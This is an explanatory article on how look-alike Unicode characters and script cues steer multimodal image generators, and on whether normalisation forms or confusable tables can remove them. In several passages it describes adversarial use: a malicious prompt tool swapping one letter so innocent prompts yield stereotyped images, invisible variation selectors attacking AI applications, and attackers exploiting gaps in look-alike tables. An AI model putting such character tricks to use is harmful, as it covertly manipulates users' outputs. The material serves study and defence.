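# Input normalisation against spurious correlations and look-alike characters in multimodal models

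## How characters reach a multimodal model and what normalising them means

Input normalisation rewrites text into a standard form before a program processes it. A search engine does this when it treats "Café" and "cafe" as the same query. Multimodal models, which handle text together with images or other kinds of data, learn from captions gathered from the web. Besides the meanings of words, they pick up links between single characters and the content of pictures, so one Greek letter in an English prompt can fill a generated city with Greek buildings. Replacing that letter with the English one it resembles would prevent this, but the same replacement would damage text deliberately written in Greek, and much of the difficulty is in telling the two cases apart. Researchers have tested normalisation mainly on text-only systems, with few direct tests on image generators.

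### From keyboard to image

A computer stores the prompt "A city in bright sunshine" as a row of numbers, one for each character. The Unicode standard assigns these numbers, called code points, which programmers write in hexadecimal (base 16) after "U+". Version 18.0 of the standard, which the Unicode Consortium (2026) published in September, covers 172,808 characters.

Unicode assigns code points by script, a script being a set of characters used to write one or more languages, such as Latin, Greek or Arabic. Two letters from different scripts get different code points even when printers have drawn them identically for centuries. The first letter of the prompt therefore has at least three candidates:

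| Letter | Code point | Bytes in UTF-8, the usual storage format |
|---|---|---|
| Latin A | U+0041 | 41 |
| Greek Α | U+0391 | CE 91 |
| Cyrillic А | U+0410 | D0 90 |

Homoglyphs are characters that look the same, or nearly the same, but have different code points. Unicode has standard normalisation forms for characters with more than one encoding, but these do not merge homoglyphs. Moe and Roald (2026) point this out in *Stringalign*, a paper on software for comparing transcriptions. Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, display nothing but still add a code point to the text.

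If the system has a normaliser, it usually works at this stage, on the code points. The tokenizer then cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number in that vocabulary. The model uses each number to look up a vector, a list of values adjusted during training. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a text-only comparison of 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizers, describes the procedure in detail. After the lookup, the shape of the letter plays no further part. Three characters that look like the same A are now different inputs, and any resemblance between their vectors has to come from training.

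The text encoder takes the tokenized prompt's vectors and produces the vectors that steer image generation. For several years the usual choice was CLIP, which has a text network and an image network. Its developers trained the two together on 400 million image and caption pairs, so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. In OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, a second network converts CLIP's text vector into a matching image vector, and a decoder draws a picture from that. Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open generator, is also guided by CLIP's text encoder.

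Newer image generators often use a text encoder other than CLIP. *Follow the Flow* (2025) examines FLUX, which uses T5, and SANA, which uses Gemma, alongside SDXL-Turbo, which still uses CLIP. *i1* (2026) describes an open image generator whose developers tried encoders from the T5Gemma, Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL families, as well as FG-CLIP 2. CLIP puts most of a prompt's meaning into a single summary token, while T5 and Gemma spread it over many, so a result about stray characters in CLIP may not hold for a generator built on Gemma.

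*Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) shows how a different A can change the picture. The researchers gave DALL-E 2 the prompt about the city twice. With the Latin A, it drew cities in various architectural styles, but with the Greek A, it drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which looked like Athens, with Mount Lycabettus in view. The letter was only the article, so the request had not changed. This is a spurious correlation, a link learned from training data between an input feature and an output, where the feature has no bearing on what the user asked for. The same link is useful when a user types the name of a Greek town in Greek letters.

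### Which characters get through the tokenizer

Whether the Greek A reaches the encoder depends on the tokenizer. UTF-8 writes every character as one to four bytes, and a byte can take only 256 values. A tokenizer whose vocabulary contains all 256 can therefore represent any text, including the Greek A. *Training Multilingual Pre-trained Language Model with Byte-level Subwords* (2021) describes this for a text-only model. Training merges bytes that often occur together, so most characters become a single token or part of a longer one, while a rare character becomes several consecutive tokens.

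A model can receive characters it has rarely seen in training. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) estimates that in the language model Qwen3.8, fallback byte tokens make up about 0.2% of all tokens. Most of these come from rare Chinese characters, some Korean syllables, emoji, control characters and scripts missing from the vocabulary. A Greek or Cyrillic A is common enough on the web that it probably has a token with a well-trained vector, so it can carry a strong association. A look-alike from a rarely used script would more likely reach the model as a sequence of rarely seen bytes, with effects that are harder to predict.

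Other tokenizers start from characters. The SentencePiece library, which produced the tokenizers of Llama and Gemma, has a setting called character coverage. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) explains that this setting determines what share of the characters in the training text enters the base vocabulary, usually about 0.9995. Llama and Gemma encode the remaining characters as bytes. A tokenizer without that fallback replaces each of them with the same "unknown" token. T5's tokenizer cannot represent even a curly brace, and Altıntaş and colleagues note that this makes the model a poor fit for many programming languages.

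An "unknown" token is a crude form of normalisation. If neither a Greek letter nor a Korean one is in the vocabulary, both reach the encoder as the same number, so they cannot bias the picture towards Greece in one case and Korea in the other. But a whole prompt in either script then becomes a string of identical unknown tokens. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) reports multimodal results consistent with this. It tested two image generators on two English prompts translated into 11 languages. One generator used a T5 encoder and the other used ByT5, a relative of T5 that works directly on bytes. The T5 version showed basic understanding of German, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian, but its pictures for Greek, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean were unrelated to the text. The ByT5 version handled all 11. Tokenization does not explain the whole difference,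 since ByT5 had also been pretrained on text in more than a hundred languages.

Byte-level tokenizers can also have gaps in their vocabularies. If developers mistakenly train one without first supplying all 256 byte values, any value absent from the training text is permanently missing, and the tokenizer cannot fully encode text that contains it. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examines this defect in text-only models.

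### Accident, habit and attack

Odd characters get into prompts in three ways, and they call for different treatment.

Some unusual characters get into text by accident. Altıntaş and colleagues built much of their benchmark from such accidents: Turkish typed on an English keyboard (which turns ş into s), errors made by software that reads scanned pages, and zero-width characters that disrupt spacing. Nobody intended these changes to mean anything, so restoring the usual characters only helps.

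Users include other characters on purpose. Someone who writes in Korean may leave a place name in Korean letters in an English prompt, perhaps because it has no settled Latin spelling. Struppek and colleagues warn that mapping all such characters to Latin ones would stop people from naming things in their own languages. They also suggest that the script effect could be useful. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion tend to produce Western imagery by default, and a character from the user's own script can shift the picture towards the user's surroundings.

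Attackers can also introduce unusual characters deliberately. In the same paper's scenario, a malicious tool for writing prompts swaps a letter in an unimportant word, so that an innocent description produces stereotyped or racist pictures and the user can't see why. Attackers can also use invisible characters such as variation selectors, which normally choose between styles of the preceding character. When it released Unicode 18.0, the Unicode Consortium added recommendations for making misused variation selectors visible, citing research in which sequences of them were used to attack AI applications. Unlike a careless typist, an attacker can look for gaps, so a table that repairs 99 typing accidents in 100 may offer no protection against someone who has read it and uses the one it misses.

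Code points do not record why a character was entered. The Greek A in the city prompt is U+0391 whether it came from a keyboard setting left on, a Greek speaker, or someone tampering with the text.

### What a normaliser guarantees

A normaliser is a function N that rewrites text so that variants judged equivalent become the same string. Two texts x and y belong to the same group when N(x) = N(y), so every text belongs to exactly one group. The shared output is the group's canonical form.

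A sensible normaliser also satisfies N(N(x)) = N(x), so normalising twice gives the same result as normalising once. Each canonical form therefore belongs to its own group. A look-alike table, which lists the replacement for each homoglyph, can break this condition. Suppose the table maps the Coptic letter ⲥ to the Greek symbol ϲ, and ϲ to the Latin c. One pass over a Coptic ⲥ gives ϲ and a second gives c, so two parts of a system that each apply the table once can end up with different strings. The table in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) avoids this problem by mapping ⲥ directly to c. Versions before 7.0 did not avoid it in every case.

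Now place N in front of a model f, so that the model receives N(x) and never x itself. If x and y are in the same group, then N(x) and N(y) are the same string, and so

f(N(x)) = f(N(y)).

For an image generator, which starts from random noise, this means the same picture from the same noise, or the same distribution of pictures over many runs. The argument doesn't depend on any property of f, so it holds for CLIP or Gemma, however well or badly the model is trained, and an attacker can't break it by choosing a different input from the same group. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) bases its defence against deliberate typos in text-only classifiers on this structure.

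It covers only the characters in the group, however. If an attacker finds a look-alike A that the table omits, N passes it on unchanged, and the model reacts as it would have without a normaliser. Normalisation removes some of the inputs that trigger the correlation but leaves the correlation itself in the model's weights.

A normaliser can treat look-alike characters equally and still treat them incorrectly. One that turned all three As into the Greek one would satisfy the equation but give every user pictures of Athens. The choice of canonical form therefore matters as much as the grouping, and for an image generator that is already trained, it has to be text that the model handles well. Jones and colleagues could use an arbitrary encoding because they trained their classifiers on the encoded text.

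### Missed variants and wrong merges

If we knew which texts mean the same, we could divide a normaliser's errors into two kinds. One is a missed variant, where the normaliser leaves a text unchanged that it should have mapped to the canonical form, so the spurious correlation can still affect the model. The other is a wrong merge, where it maps two texts with different meanings to the same string. The model then loses something the user said, and no later step can recover it from the normalised string.

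A three-letter word is enough to show how the errors pull against each other. The Russian word for litter, сор, is in most fonts indistinguishable from the English "cop". Consider three rules and three prompts that ask for a photo of one or the other:

| Rule | "cop" with a Cyrillic о in the middle | сор in Cyrillic, as a disguise for "cop" | сор in Cyrillic, meaning litter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | missed variant | missed variant | correct |
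| Convert Cyrillic look-alikes only in words that also contain Latin letters | correct | missed variant | correct |
| Convert every Cyrillic look-alike | correct | correct | wrong merge |

Going from the first rule to the second removes an error and has no downside in this example. The third rule also handles the last disguised spelling, but it gives the Russian speaker a picture of a police officer by mistake. A better table of letters would not fix this, because the last two columns contain the same code points, and a function must return the same output for the same input. A normaliser that used the surrounding words could do better when the whole prompt is in Russian, but it would often have to guess when the prompt mixes languages.

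Misspellings have the same structure. In an example from Jones and colleagues, "aut" is one typo away from both "at" and "aunt", so a normaliser must either merge the two words wrongly or put "aut" in the wrong group for one of them. Jones and colleagues call the two aims stability (all variants of a text get the same encoding) and fidelity (different texts keep different encodings), and describe them as inherently competing. A system that maps every sentence to a single string has perfect stability but is useless, while one that leaves every sentence unchanged has perfect fidelity but gives hardly any protection.

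Groups of look-alike characters can also grow larger than intended. If a normaliser merges x with y and y with z, it must also merge x with z, even though x and z may not look much alike. Unicode's test for look-alike strings works this way, and the Unicode Consortium accepts that it is too inclusive in some cases in exchange for a simple and fast method. The test treats the digit 1 and the letter l as the same. This does little harm when checking whether two account names are confusingly similar, but a prompt for a jersey with the number 11 would lose the number.

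Deleting all invisible characters mostly works in English, but it can change the meaning of Persian text. The Persian words for "a letter" and "names of" differ only by a zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that keeps two neighbouring letters from connecting. How much it matters if a normaliser merges two such words depends on the task. Jones and colleagues give an example from arithmetic, in which a system that only has to tell odd numbers from even ones can safely encode 2 and 6 alike, but one that needs the remainder after division by three cannot. An image generator has to handle whatever its users ask for, so it is hard to say in advance which distinctions a normaliser can safely remove.

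## How the script of a character becomes a cue for image content

The Greek A in the city prompt was one of many single-character changes that Struppek and colleagues tried on DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion v1.5 in the second half of 2022. Like ordinary users, they typed prompts and looked at the results. To avoid picking the most striking examples, they showed all four pictures DALL-E 2 returned for each prompt. Most of the changed letters, including the one in the city prompt, were in minor words like "a" and "of".

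### Single letters in short prompts

The researchers replaced the o in "of" in the prompt "A photo of an actress" with look-alike characters from other scripts. With the original Latin letter, DALL-E 2 drew women from various cultural backgrounds. With the Korean ㅇ, the Arabic ه or a round character from Oriya, a script of eastern India, the faces, clothing and jewellery followed stereotypes of the corresponding region. Stable Diffusion showed much the same effect, though sometimes less clearly. "A photo of a flag" normally produced American flags, but a Greek A produced Greek flags and a Cyrillic А produced flags from a wide range of European countries. In a prompt for a sunny city, the Scandinavian Å led to small, colourful houses by the water, much like those in Trondheim or Bergen.

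Unicode classes some of these characters as Latin letters, including Å and ọ, an o with a dot below that occurs in Vietnamese and several African languages. DALL-E 2 responded to ọ with Vietnamese imagery and Stable Diffusion with African imagery. A normaliser that only looks for letters from the wrong script would let both Å and ọ through. The models seem to have learned which pictures a character tends to accompany, and these often, but not necessarily, correspond to its script. Struppek and colleagues infer this from how the models behave. CLIP's training captions are not public, so outsiders can't count how often a Greek letter appeared beside a picture of Greece.

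A look-alike inside an important word can also make the model leave out something the user asked for, presumably because the tokenizer no longer produces the familiar token. When the researchers typed "Big Ben in the rain" with a Cyrillic В in "Ben", DALL-E 2 drew rainy places without the tower. To remove New York from a picture, they had to change a letter in both "New" and "York". Restoring the Latin letters would fix these omissions as well as the cultural shift.

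### How far the pictures move

To measure the shift, Struppek and colleagues wrote thirty short prompts: ten about people, ten about buildings, and ten about other things that vary by culture, such as food, dress and religion. Each prompt has a gap where an adjective could go, as in "A small … town". For every prompt, they generated a hundred Stable Diffusion pictures with the gap left empty and a hundred with a single character in it. Both sets used the same random seeds, so each pair of pictures started from the same noise.

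Their main measure, Relative Bias, uses OpenCLIP, a model of the same kind as CLIP but with different training data. OpenCLIP scores how well a picture matches a text that names the expected culture, such as "A small Greek town". The score S is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors of picture and text point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Let x be a picture from the plain prompt, x̃ its counterpart from the prompt with the extra character, and z the text that names the culture. Over N pairs,

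Relative Bias = (1/N) Σ [S(x̃, z) − S(x, z)] / S(x, z).

An invented example with two pairs of pictures shows how Relative Bias is calculated. For "A small town", the plain picture scores 0.20 against "A small Greek town" and the picture with the Greek ο scores 0.28, an increase of 0.08/0.20, or 40%. For "A famous monument", the plain picture already scores 0.25 because it looks a little like a temple, and the Greek ο raises the score to 0.30, an increase of 20%. The Relative Bias is the average of the two increases, 30%, not the share of pictures that look Greek. The same gain in score gives a larger percentage when the plain picture's score is low.

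For a second measure that is easier to interpret, the researchers gave the same pictures to BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, and asked, for example, whether the building was in Greek style. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.5, without and then with the character.

| Inserted character | People | Buildings | Food, dress, religion and similar |
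|---|---|---|---|
| Greek ο | 0.8% → 9.8% | 6.9% → 54.5% | 8.9% → 43.3% |
| Cyrillic о | 0.5% → 1.3% | 0% → 10.5% | 1.9% → 8.9% |
| Arabic ه | 4.7% → 45.4% | 0% → 39.1% | 15.8% → 60.0% |
| Korean ㅇ | 0.8% → 67.7% | 0% → 3.4% | 21.8% → 55.7% |
| ọ, scored as African | 12.3% → 99.1% | 0.9% → 34.8% | 19.7% → 64.1% |

The effect is large but varies by character. The Greek letter mainly changes buildings, while the Korean letter changes people and barely affects buildings. The character ọ causes the largest shift, to 99.1%.

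These numbers probably overstate the effect of swapping a letter inside "of". A character standing alone in the place of an adjective is a stronger hint, and some of the prompts, such as "A photo of the national flag", already imply a country. The baseline prompts also had no added character, and a stray Latin o would have been a better control. However, the same insertions had little effect after the researchers retrained the text encoder to treat the five characters as Latin letters, which is indirect evidence that merely adding a character was not the main cause. BLIP-2 may also introduce stereotypes about what, say, an African person looks like, although its answers broadly agree with Relative Bias.

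The researchers repeated the test on Stable Diffusion v2.1, which uses an OpenCLIP text encoder instead of OpenAI's CLIP. The Cyrillic effect almost disappeared, but the Korean one grew, and BLIP-2 detected Korean style in 46.4% of the building pictures. The correlation therefore occurs with both encoders, but its strength for a given character has to be measured for each model.

### Tracing the cue to the text encoder

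Pictures alone do not show where in the system the association lies. Struppek and colleagues therefore examined CLIP's text encoder directly, using the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Researchers had used this test to check, for instance, whether a model's vector for "programmer" lies closer to "man" than to "woman". In the Greek version, set A holds ten Latin letters and set B ten Greek ones. Set X holds seven words such as "American", "Western" and "Berlin", and set Y seven such as "Athens", "Hellenic" and "Crete", all in Latin letters. Each word w gets a score:

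s(w) = (mean similarity of w to the letters in A) − (mean similarity of w to the letters in B).

The effect size compares the two sets of words:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the words).

If the encoder did not associate letters with cultures, d would be near zero. A positive d means that the encoder associates the Western words more with the Latin letters and the Greek words more with the Greek letters. With two sets of equal size, d cannot exceed 2.

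CLIP came close to that ceiling. The effect size was 1.86 for Cyrillic, 1.81 for both Greek and Arabic, 1.61 for Korean and 1.07 for the letters that the researchers label African. All five were statistically significant. For Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic the p-value was 0.0003, about the lowest possible, because there are 3,432 ways to split fourteen words into two sets of seven, and 1 in 3,432 is about 0.0003. A multilingual version of CLIP showed no significant association.

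The effect size d measures how cleanly the words separate, not how much a picture will change. Cyrillic has the highest d of the five scripts but the weakest effect on the pictures. A developer who tested only the encoder would have ranked the characters' importance incorrectly.

The embedding-difference experiment connects the encoder to the pictures. The researchers encoded the Latin o and the Korean ㅇ separately and subtracted one result from the other. They then encoded the ordinary English prompt "A man sitting at a table", added the difference, and let Stable Diffusion draw from the sum. In symbols, with E for the encoder, the generator received

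E("A man sitting at a table") + E("ㅇ") − E("o").

The pictures took on Korean features even though the prompt contained no Korean character. The same procedure worked with characters from other scripts, including Arabic and Bengali.

The image network receives only the encoder's vectors, so the cue had to pass through them. The experiment also shows that the cue can be separated from the prompt. The difference between the vectors of two isolated letters gives a direction in CLIP's vector space, and moving an unrelated sentence in that direction changes the culture in the picture. The image network still has to have learned what to draw there, and Struppek and colleagues describe the effect as an interaction between it and the encoder. They support this step with example pictures but no score.

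In a plot of CLIP's vectors for single characters, those from the same script cluster together, which fits this account. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) reports a similar pattern in text-only large language models, where Latin text occupies a broad region and other scripts form more compact clusters. A model needs to track script to write Hindi or Greek correctly, so the clusters are not a fault in themselves, but they become one when an image generator uses a character's script as a cue for scenery.

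### When the rest of the prompt is stronger

Struppek and colleagues kept all of these prompts short so that the models could reliably draw what they described. In longer prompts, the effect can weaken or disappear. The researchers tried replacing single letters in a prompt that described a close-up of a black-haired woman and then listed style terms such as "fashion editorial" and "studio photography". Where changing one letter did little, changing two or three could restore part of the effect.

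Explicit content in the prompt can also override the cue. A celebrity's name largely determines what the face should look like, and a request for blond hair makes a Korean or African appearance less likely. The character seems to have the most influence over details the prompt leaves unspecified. Short, generic prompts would therefore be the most vulnerable, and they also give a user the least reason to suspect a problem with the text.

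Some changes were hard to measure because they affected colours or surroundings without pointing to a particular culture. A normaliser that mapped the character to its Latin look-alike would prevent these changes too, but a test that covers only cultural features would not measure this benefit.

### Whole prompts in other languages

A single odd letter is a special case of a broader conflict between a prompt's meaning (its semantics) and the language and script it is written in (its surface). *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026), short for "Surface-over-Semantics", studied this conflict in seven image generators. Each prompt describes a person by cultural identity, as in "A photo of a German person". Combining 171 identities, three wordings and the words "person", "woman" and "man" gave 1,539 prompts in English. Native speakers translated them into thirteen other languages, and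 each generator produced one image per prompt.

Suppose the prompt asks in Korean for a German man. If the generator follows the meaning, the picture should resemble its other pictures of Germans. If it follows the surface, the picture should resemble whatever else Korean prompts produce. The researchers therefore turned every picture into a vector and computed two kinds of average: sem(c), over all pictures for the identity c in any language, and sur(l), over all pictures from prompts in the language l, whatever the identity. Both averages pool the pictures of all seven generators. For a picture with the vector e,

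SoS = cos(sem(c), e) − cos(sur(l), e).

If the picture of the German man had a similarity of 0.71 to the average German picture and 0.78 to the average picture from a Korean prompt (again, invented numbers), its score would be −0.07. A negative score means that the surface had the stronger influence.

To check the score, three annotators with German, Indian and Chinese backgrounds looked at 450 pictures and chose the best-fitting culture from five options: the one named in the prompt, one that matched the prompt's language, and three random others. The score agreed with their majority vote in 74.0% of cases. CLIPScore, an older measure that compares pictures with captions, did slightly better at 78.2%. Without the English prompts, the new score did better, at 79.1% against 76.3% for CLIPScore. When the new score classed a picture as following the surface, it was right 94.8% of the time. The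 annotators agreed only moderately with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they differed mostly over the random options.

The mean scores for four of the generators are:

| Generator | Text encoder | Mean SoS score |
|---|---|---|
| AltDiffusion-m9 | XLM-R, a multilingual language model | 0.05 |
| Kandinsky 3 | Flan-UL2, a relative of T5 | −0.007 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | a multilingual encoder and CLIP | −0.043 |
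| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP and OpenCLIP | −0.048 |

Stable Diffusion v2.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev also had negative means. Of the seven models, only AltDiffusion followed the meaning on average, but the surface still dominated for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which were not among its training languages. This suggests that a model relies on the surface when it fails to capture the meaning of the text. Turkish fits this explanation less well, because AltDiffusion does not officially support it either, yet Holtermann and colleagues do not list it among the languages where the surface dominated. A multilingual encoder does not guarantee a good result either, as Kandinsky 2.1 shows.

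Every generator except AltDiffusion had a "strong" surface tendency in at least two languages, and some in as many as six. The researchers define "strong" as falling in the lowest quarter of all generator-language pairs, so some pairs were bound to qualify. The count therefore shows how the problem is spread across the generators but not how serious it is.

A negative score means that the picture resembles others from the same language, which doesn't always reflect a cultural stereotype. A model that fails to understand a language can repeat imagery unrelated to the country. For several Asian languages and Amharic, Kandinsky 3 often drew butterflies and dreamlike scenes. Kandinsky 2.1 produced pictures with blood for more than 24% of Chinese prompts. In other cases the link is plainly cultural. AltDiffusion drew people in saris in more than 16% of the pictures from Hindi prompts, although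 those prompts asked for people of all 171 identities.

Holtermann and colleagues also looked at where in the encoder the effect builds up. A text encoder works in layers, each revising the vectors it receives from the one before. The researchers generated images from the intermediate vectors at every fourth layer of the encoders of Stable Diffusion v2.1 and Kandinsky 3. In the early layers the scores were only slightly negative, apart from Amharic in Stable Diffusion, and in later layers they fell further. From layer 20 onwards in Kandinsky 3, the scores for European languages moved back towards zero, while those for most Asian languages became more negative.

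Part of this growth may occur because vectors from early layers often produce little more than noise, which can't closely resemble either Germans or the output of Korean prompts. The split in Kandinsky 3 is more informative, because by then the pictures have recognisable content. It suggests that the later layers recover a prompt's meaning when the encoder knows the language well, and strengthen the surface cue when it doesn't.

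### What changing letters cannot reach

The prompts in this study were full translations, so a Korean prompt differed from an English one in words and grammar as well as script. The study therefore cannot show which of these differences changed the image. Isolating the effect of script would require changing only the script and keeping the language fixed. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (2026) does this with Punjabi, which people write in the Gurmukhi, Shahmukhi and Latin scripts, but it tests models that answer questions about images, not models that generate them.

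Finnish uses the Latin script, yet it was among the languages with the strongest surface effects in both AltDiffusion and FLUX. Several models generated snowy forests for Finnish prompts, and Stable Diffusion included trees in more than 68% of its images for them. Many Finnish words contain ä or ö, and the experiment with Å shows that such letters can act as cues by themselves. But the Finnish for "German man", *saksalainen mies*, has no letter outside the English alphabet, so neither a look-alike table nor a rule that strips accents would change it. The cue for snow in that prompt must lie in the words or in longer sequences of letters.

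Comparisons between languages also suggest that script is only part of the cause. Holtermann and colleagues correlated the scores of pairs of languages across generators and identities. The correlation was 0.7 between Chinese and Korean, which have different scripts, but only 0.3 between Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters.

Character mapping can remove the part of the correlation that comes from a stray look-alike character in an otherwise English prompt, the case Struppek and colleagues tested, but not the part that depends on the prompt's language. To remove that part, a normaliser would have to translate the text, with a much greater risk of merging inputs that should stay distinct.

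### Generators since 2025

No published study appears to have tested look-alike characters on an image generator released in 2026. DALL-E 2 and the early versions of Stable Diffusion are several generations old, and newer systems differ in their encoders and in how they process a prompt before encoding it. The size of the effect in current products is unknown.

The closest recent evidence concerns the language of whole prompts. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested which values, such as equality or hierarchy, six systems conveyed in pictures of social situations such as a teacher talking with students. The systems included Ideogram 4.0, HiDream-O1 and FLUX.2. Switching from English to Chinese did not reverse the prevailing value in any system on any of the six dimensions measured. This need not contradict the study of seven generators, because a picture can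 show equality between teacher and students in a classroom full of Chinese or Finnish details. The result provides little evidence about faces, clothes or buildings, where the look-alike characters had their effect.

Many commercial systems also use a language model to rewrite the prompt before drawing. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examined this hidden step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every revised prompt in English, whatever language the user wrote in. In those two systems, a stray Greek A would reach the image model only if the rewriting model copied it. GPT-Image-1.5 left more than half of its revised prompts in languages other than English.

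Rewriting might therefore normalise look-alike characters by accident, but not dependably. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), a text-only study, reports that popular language models often recognise a look-alike and restore the original character, but miss some. Gemini, for example, failed to recognise a variant of the digit 7 that people can read easily.

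The rewriting step also adds cultural associations. For prompts set in Finland, all three systems inserted words such as "snow" and "pine", even when the subject was advertising, politics or family life. These prompts named the country, so they do not show whether a single foreign letter would trigger the same additions. To test whether the added words changed the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original and revised prompts to two image models that have no rewriting step. For prompts set in the United Kingdom, automatic descriptions of FLUX.2's pictures mentioned the Union Jack about 12% of the time with the original prompts and about 40% with the revised ones. Cleaning the characters in the user's text would not prevent this, because the rewriting step adds the flag afterwards.

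## Unicode normalisation forms and look-alike tables

Most programming languages include a function that converts text to one of Unicode's four normalisation forms, so a developer trying to keep stray characters out of a text encoder will probably try one of these first. The forms remove several kinds of variation, but they don't change the Greek and Cyrillic letters that altered DALL-E 2's pictures. Unicode has a separate look-alike table for such letters. Its publishers built it to detect deceptive names and advise against using it to rewrite text.

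### Equivalent characters and the four forms

The letter Å, which led DALL-E 2 to add small waterside houses to its sunny city, has three encodings. It can be the single letter U+00C5, the sign for the angstrom (a unit of length) at U+212B, or a plain A followed by the ring U+030A, a combining mark (a code point that attaches to the character before it). The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) classes all three as canonically equivalent, meaning they represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same.

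Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that are the same in some underlying sense but may look different, such as full-width Ａ and ordinary A, circled ① and plain 1, or the single-character ligature ﬁ and the letters f and i. The difference is sometimes only stylistic but can also carry meaning, as in i⁹ and i9.

The normalisation algorithm first breaks every character into its parts. NFD and NFC use only canonical decompositions, while NFKD and NFKC also use compatibility decompositions. The algorithm then puts combining marks in a fixed order, so that a D with one dot above and one below has a single encoding, whichever dot the writer typed first. NFD and NFKD stop there, but NFC and NFKC then recombine letters and marks into single characters where possible.

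A long s with a dot above, ẛ, from older Irish printing, comes out differently in each form:

| Form | What the algorithm does | Result for ẛ (U+1E9B) |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | canonical decomposition | ſ (U+017F) + dot above (U+0307) |
| NFC | canonical decomposition, then recombination | ẛ (U+1E9B) |
| NFKD | compatibility decomposition | s (U+0073) + dot above (U+0307) |
| NFKC | compatibility decomposition, then recombination | ṡ (U+1E61) |

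None of the forms changes text that uses only the basic English characters, and much text on the web is already in NFC. Applying NFC to prompts therefore has almost no downside, but it also achieves little. It ensures that all three encodings of Å lead to the same picture, but the letter may still cause the model to depict a Norwegian city such as Trondheim. NFC also replaces the ohm sign, U+2126, with the Greek capital omega, so a prompt for a resistor marked "100 Ω" ends up with a Greek character even if the user typed the unit sign.

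NFKC also turns full-width letters and the mathematical bold 𝐇 into ordinary ones. Full-width letters occur mainly in East Asian text, so they could plausibly carry a cultural cue of their own. But NFKC would change "E = mc²" on a requested T-shirt to "E = mc2", and "3½ cups" on a recipe card to "31⁄2 cups", because it expands the fraction without adding a space. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares them to converting everything to upper or lower case.

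Joining two normalised strings can produce one that is not normalised, for example when the second begins with a combining mark. A program that inserts a user's words into a template should therefore normalise the finished prompt rather than its parts. Since Unicode 4.1, a string of already assigned characters has kept the same normalised form in every later version, so a developer can normalise training captions today and users' prompts years later without a mismatch.

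### Why Cyrillic а stays Cyrillic

The algorithm can only follow decompositions recorded in Unicode's character database. The Cyrillic а (U+0430) and the Greek ο have none, so all four forms leave them unchanged. This is deliberate, because the forms merge encodings of the same character, and Unicode treats the Latin and Cyrillic letters as different characters that look alike.

Separate code points for look-alike letters are useful in practice, for example when a program converts text to lower case. Latin B becomes b, Cyrillic В becomes в and Greek Β becomes β. If the three capitals shared a code point, the program would have to guess which alphabet the writer meant. Even NFKC keeps the script when it removes the style. It turns a mathematical bold omicron into an ordinary Greek omicron, so an image generator that associates Greek letters with Greek buildings could still respond to it.

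### How Unicode computes a skeleton

For characters that merely look alike, the Unicode Consortium publishes a table called confusables.txt as part of its standard on security mechanisms. The table assigns to each listed character a prototype, one or more characters that stand for everything with that appearance. A character that is not in the table is its own prototype. Version 18.0 of the standard computes a string's skeleton in four steps:

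1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete every character that Unicode classes as ignorable by default, which covers most invisible characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again, in case the replacements contain something that decomposes.

Suppose someone writes "café" with a Cyrillic с and hides a zero-width space after the f. The first step splits é into e and an acute accent, the second deletes the zero-width space, and the third replaces the Cyrillic с with a Latin c. The fourth step changes nothing here. An ordinary "café" has the same skeleton, so the two strings count as confusable.

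Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so text containing their letters can be stored in a different order from the one shown on screen. The full procedure therefore first puts the characters in display order and swaps mirrored pairs such as < and >. It can then detect that two strings look the same in a left-to-right paragraph even if their characters are stored in different orders. This step does not change text written entirely from left to right.

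The Unicode Consortium and its volunteers collected candidates for the table by searching fonts for characters with identical shapes, and native speakers of various languages contributed others. The editors then removed pairs that were always distinct at common sizes. The table records only whether two characters are confusable, although resemblance varies greatly. The developer paultendo found that the Latin and Cyrillic o had identical shapes in 44 of 61 fonts. The Latin n and the Cyrillic п are also in the table, but they were identical in only three fonts.

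The official table also has gaps. paultendo's *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt* reports a scan of 23,317 code points in 230 fonts, which found unlisted look-alikes from 96 scripts. Nearly half of these characters are simple vertical strokes. A normaliser based on the official table would miss all 793.

### Why a skeleton makes a poor prompt

Skeletons are meant for comparing strings. For example, a website can compute the skeleton of a new user name and reject the name if an existing name has the same skeleton. The website still stores and displays the original names, so it doesn't matter what the skeletons look like.

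The look-alike table maps the digit 1 and the capital I to the letter l, the digit 0 to the capital O, and m to the pair rn, because these are hard to tell apart in many fonts. The skeleton of "10 Icelandic farmers" is therefore "lO lcelandic farrners". A tokenizer would cut this into fragments that rarely appear together in the text encoder's training data, so converting prompts to skeletons would damage ordinary English text to protect it from unusual characters.

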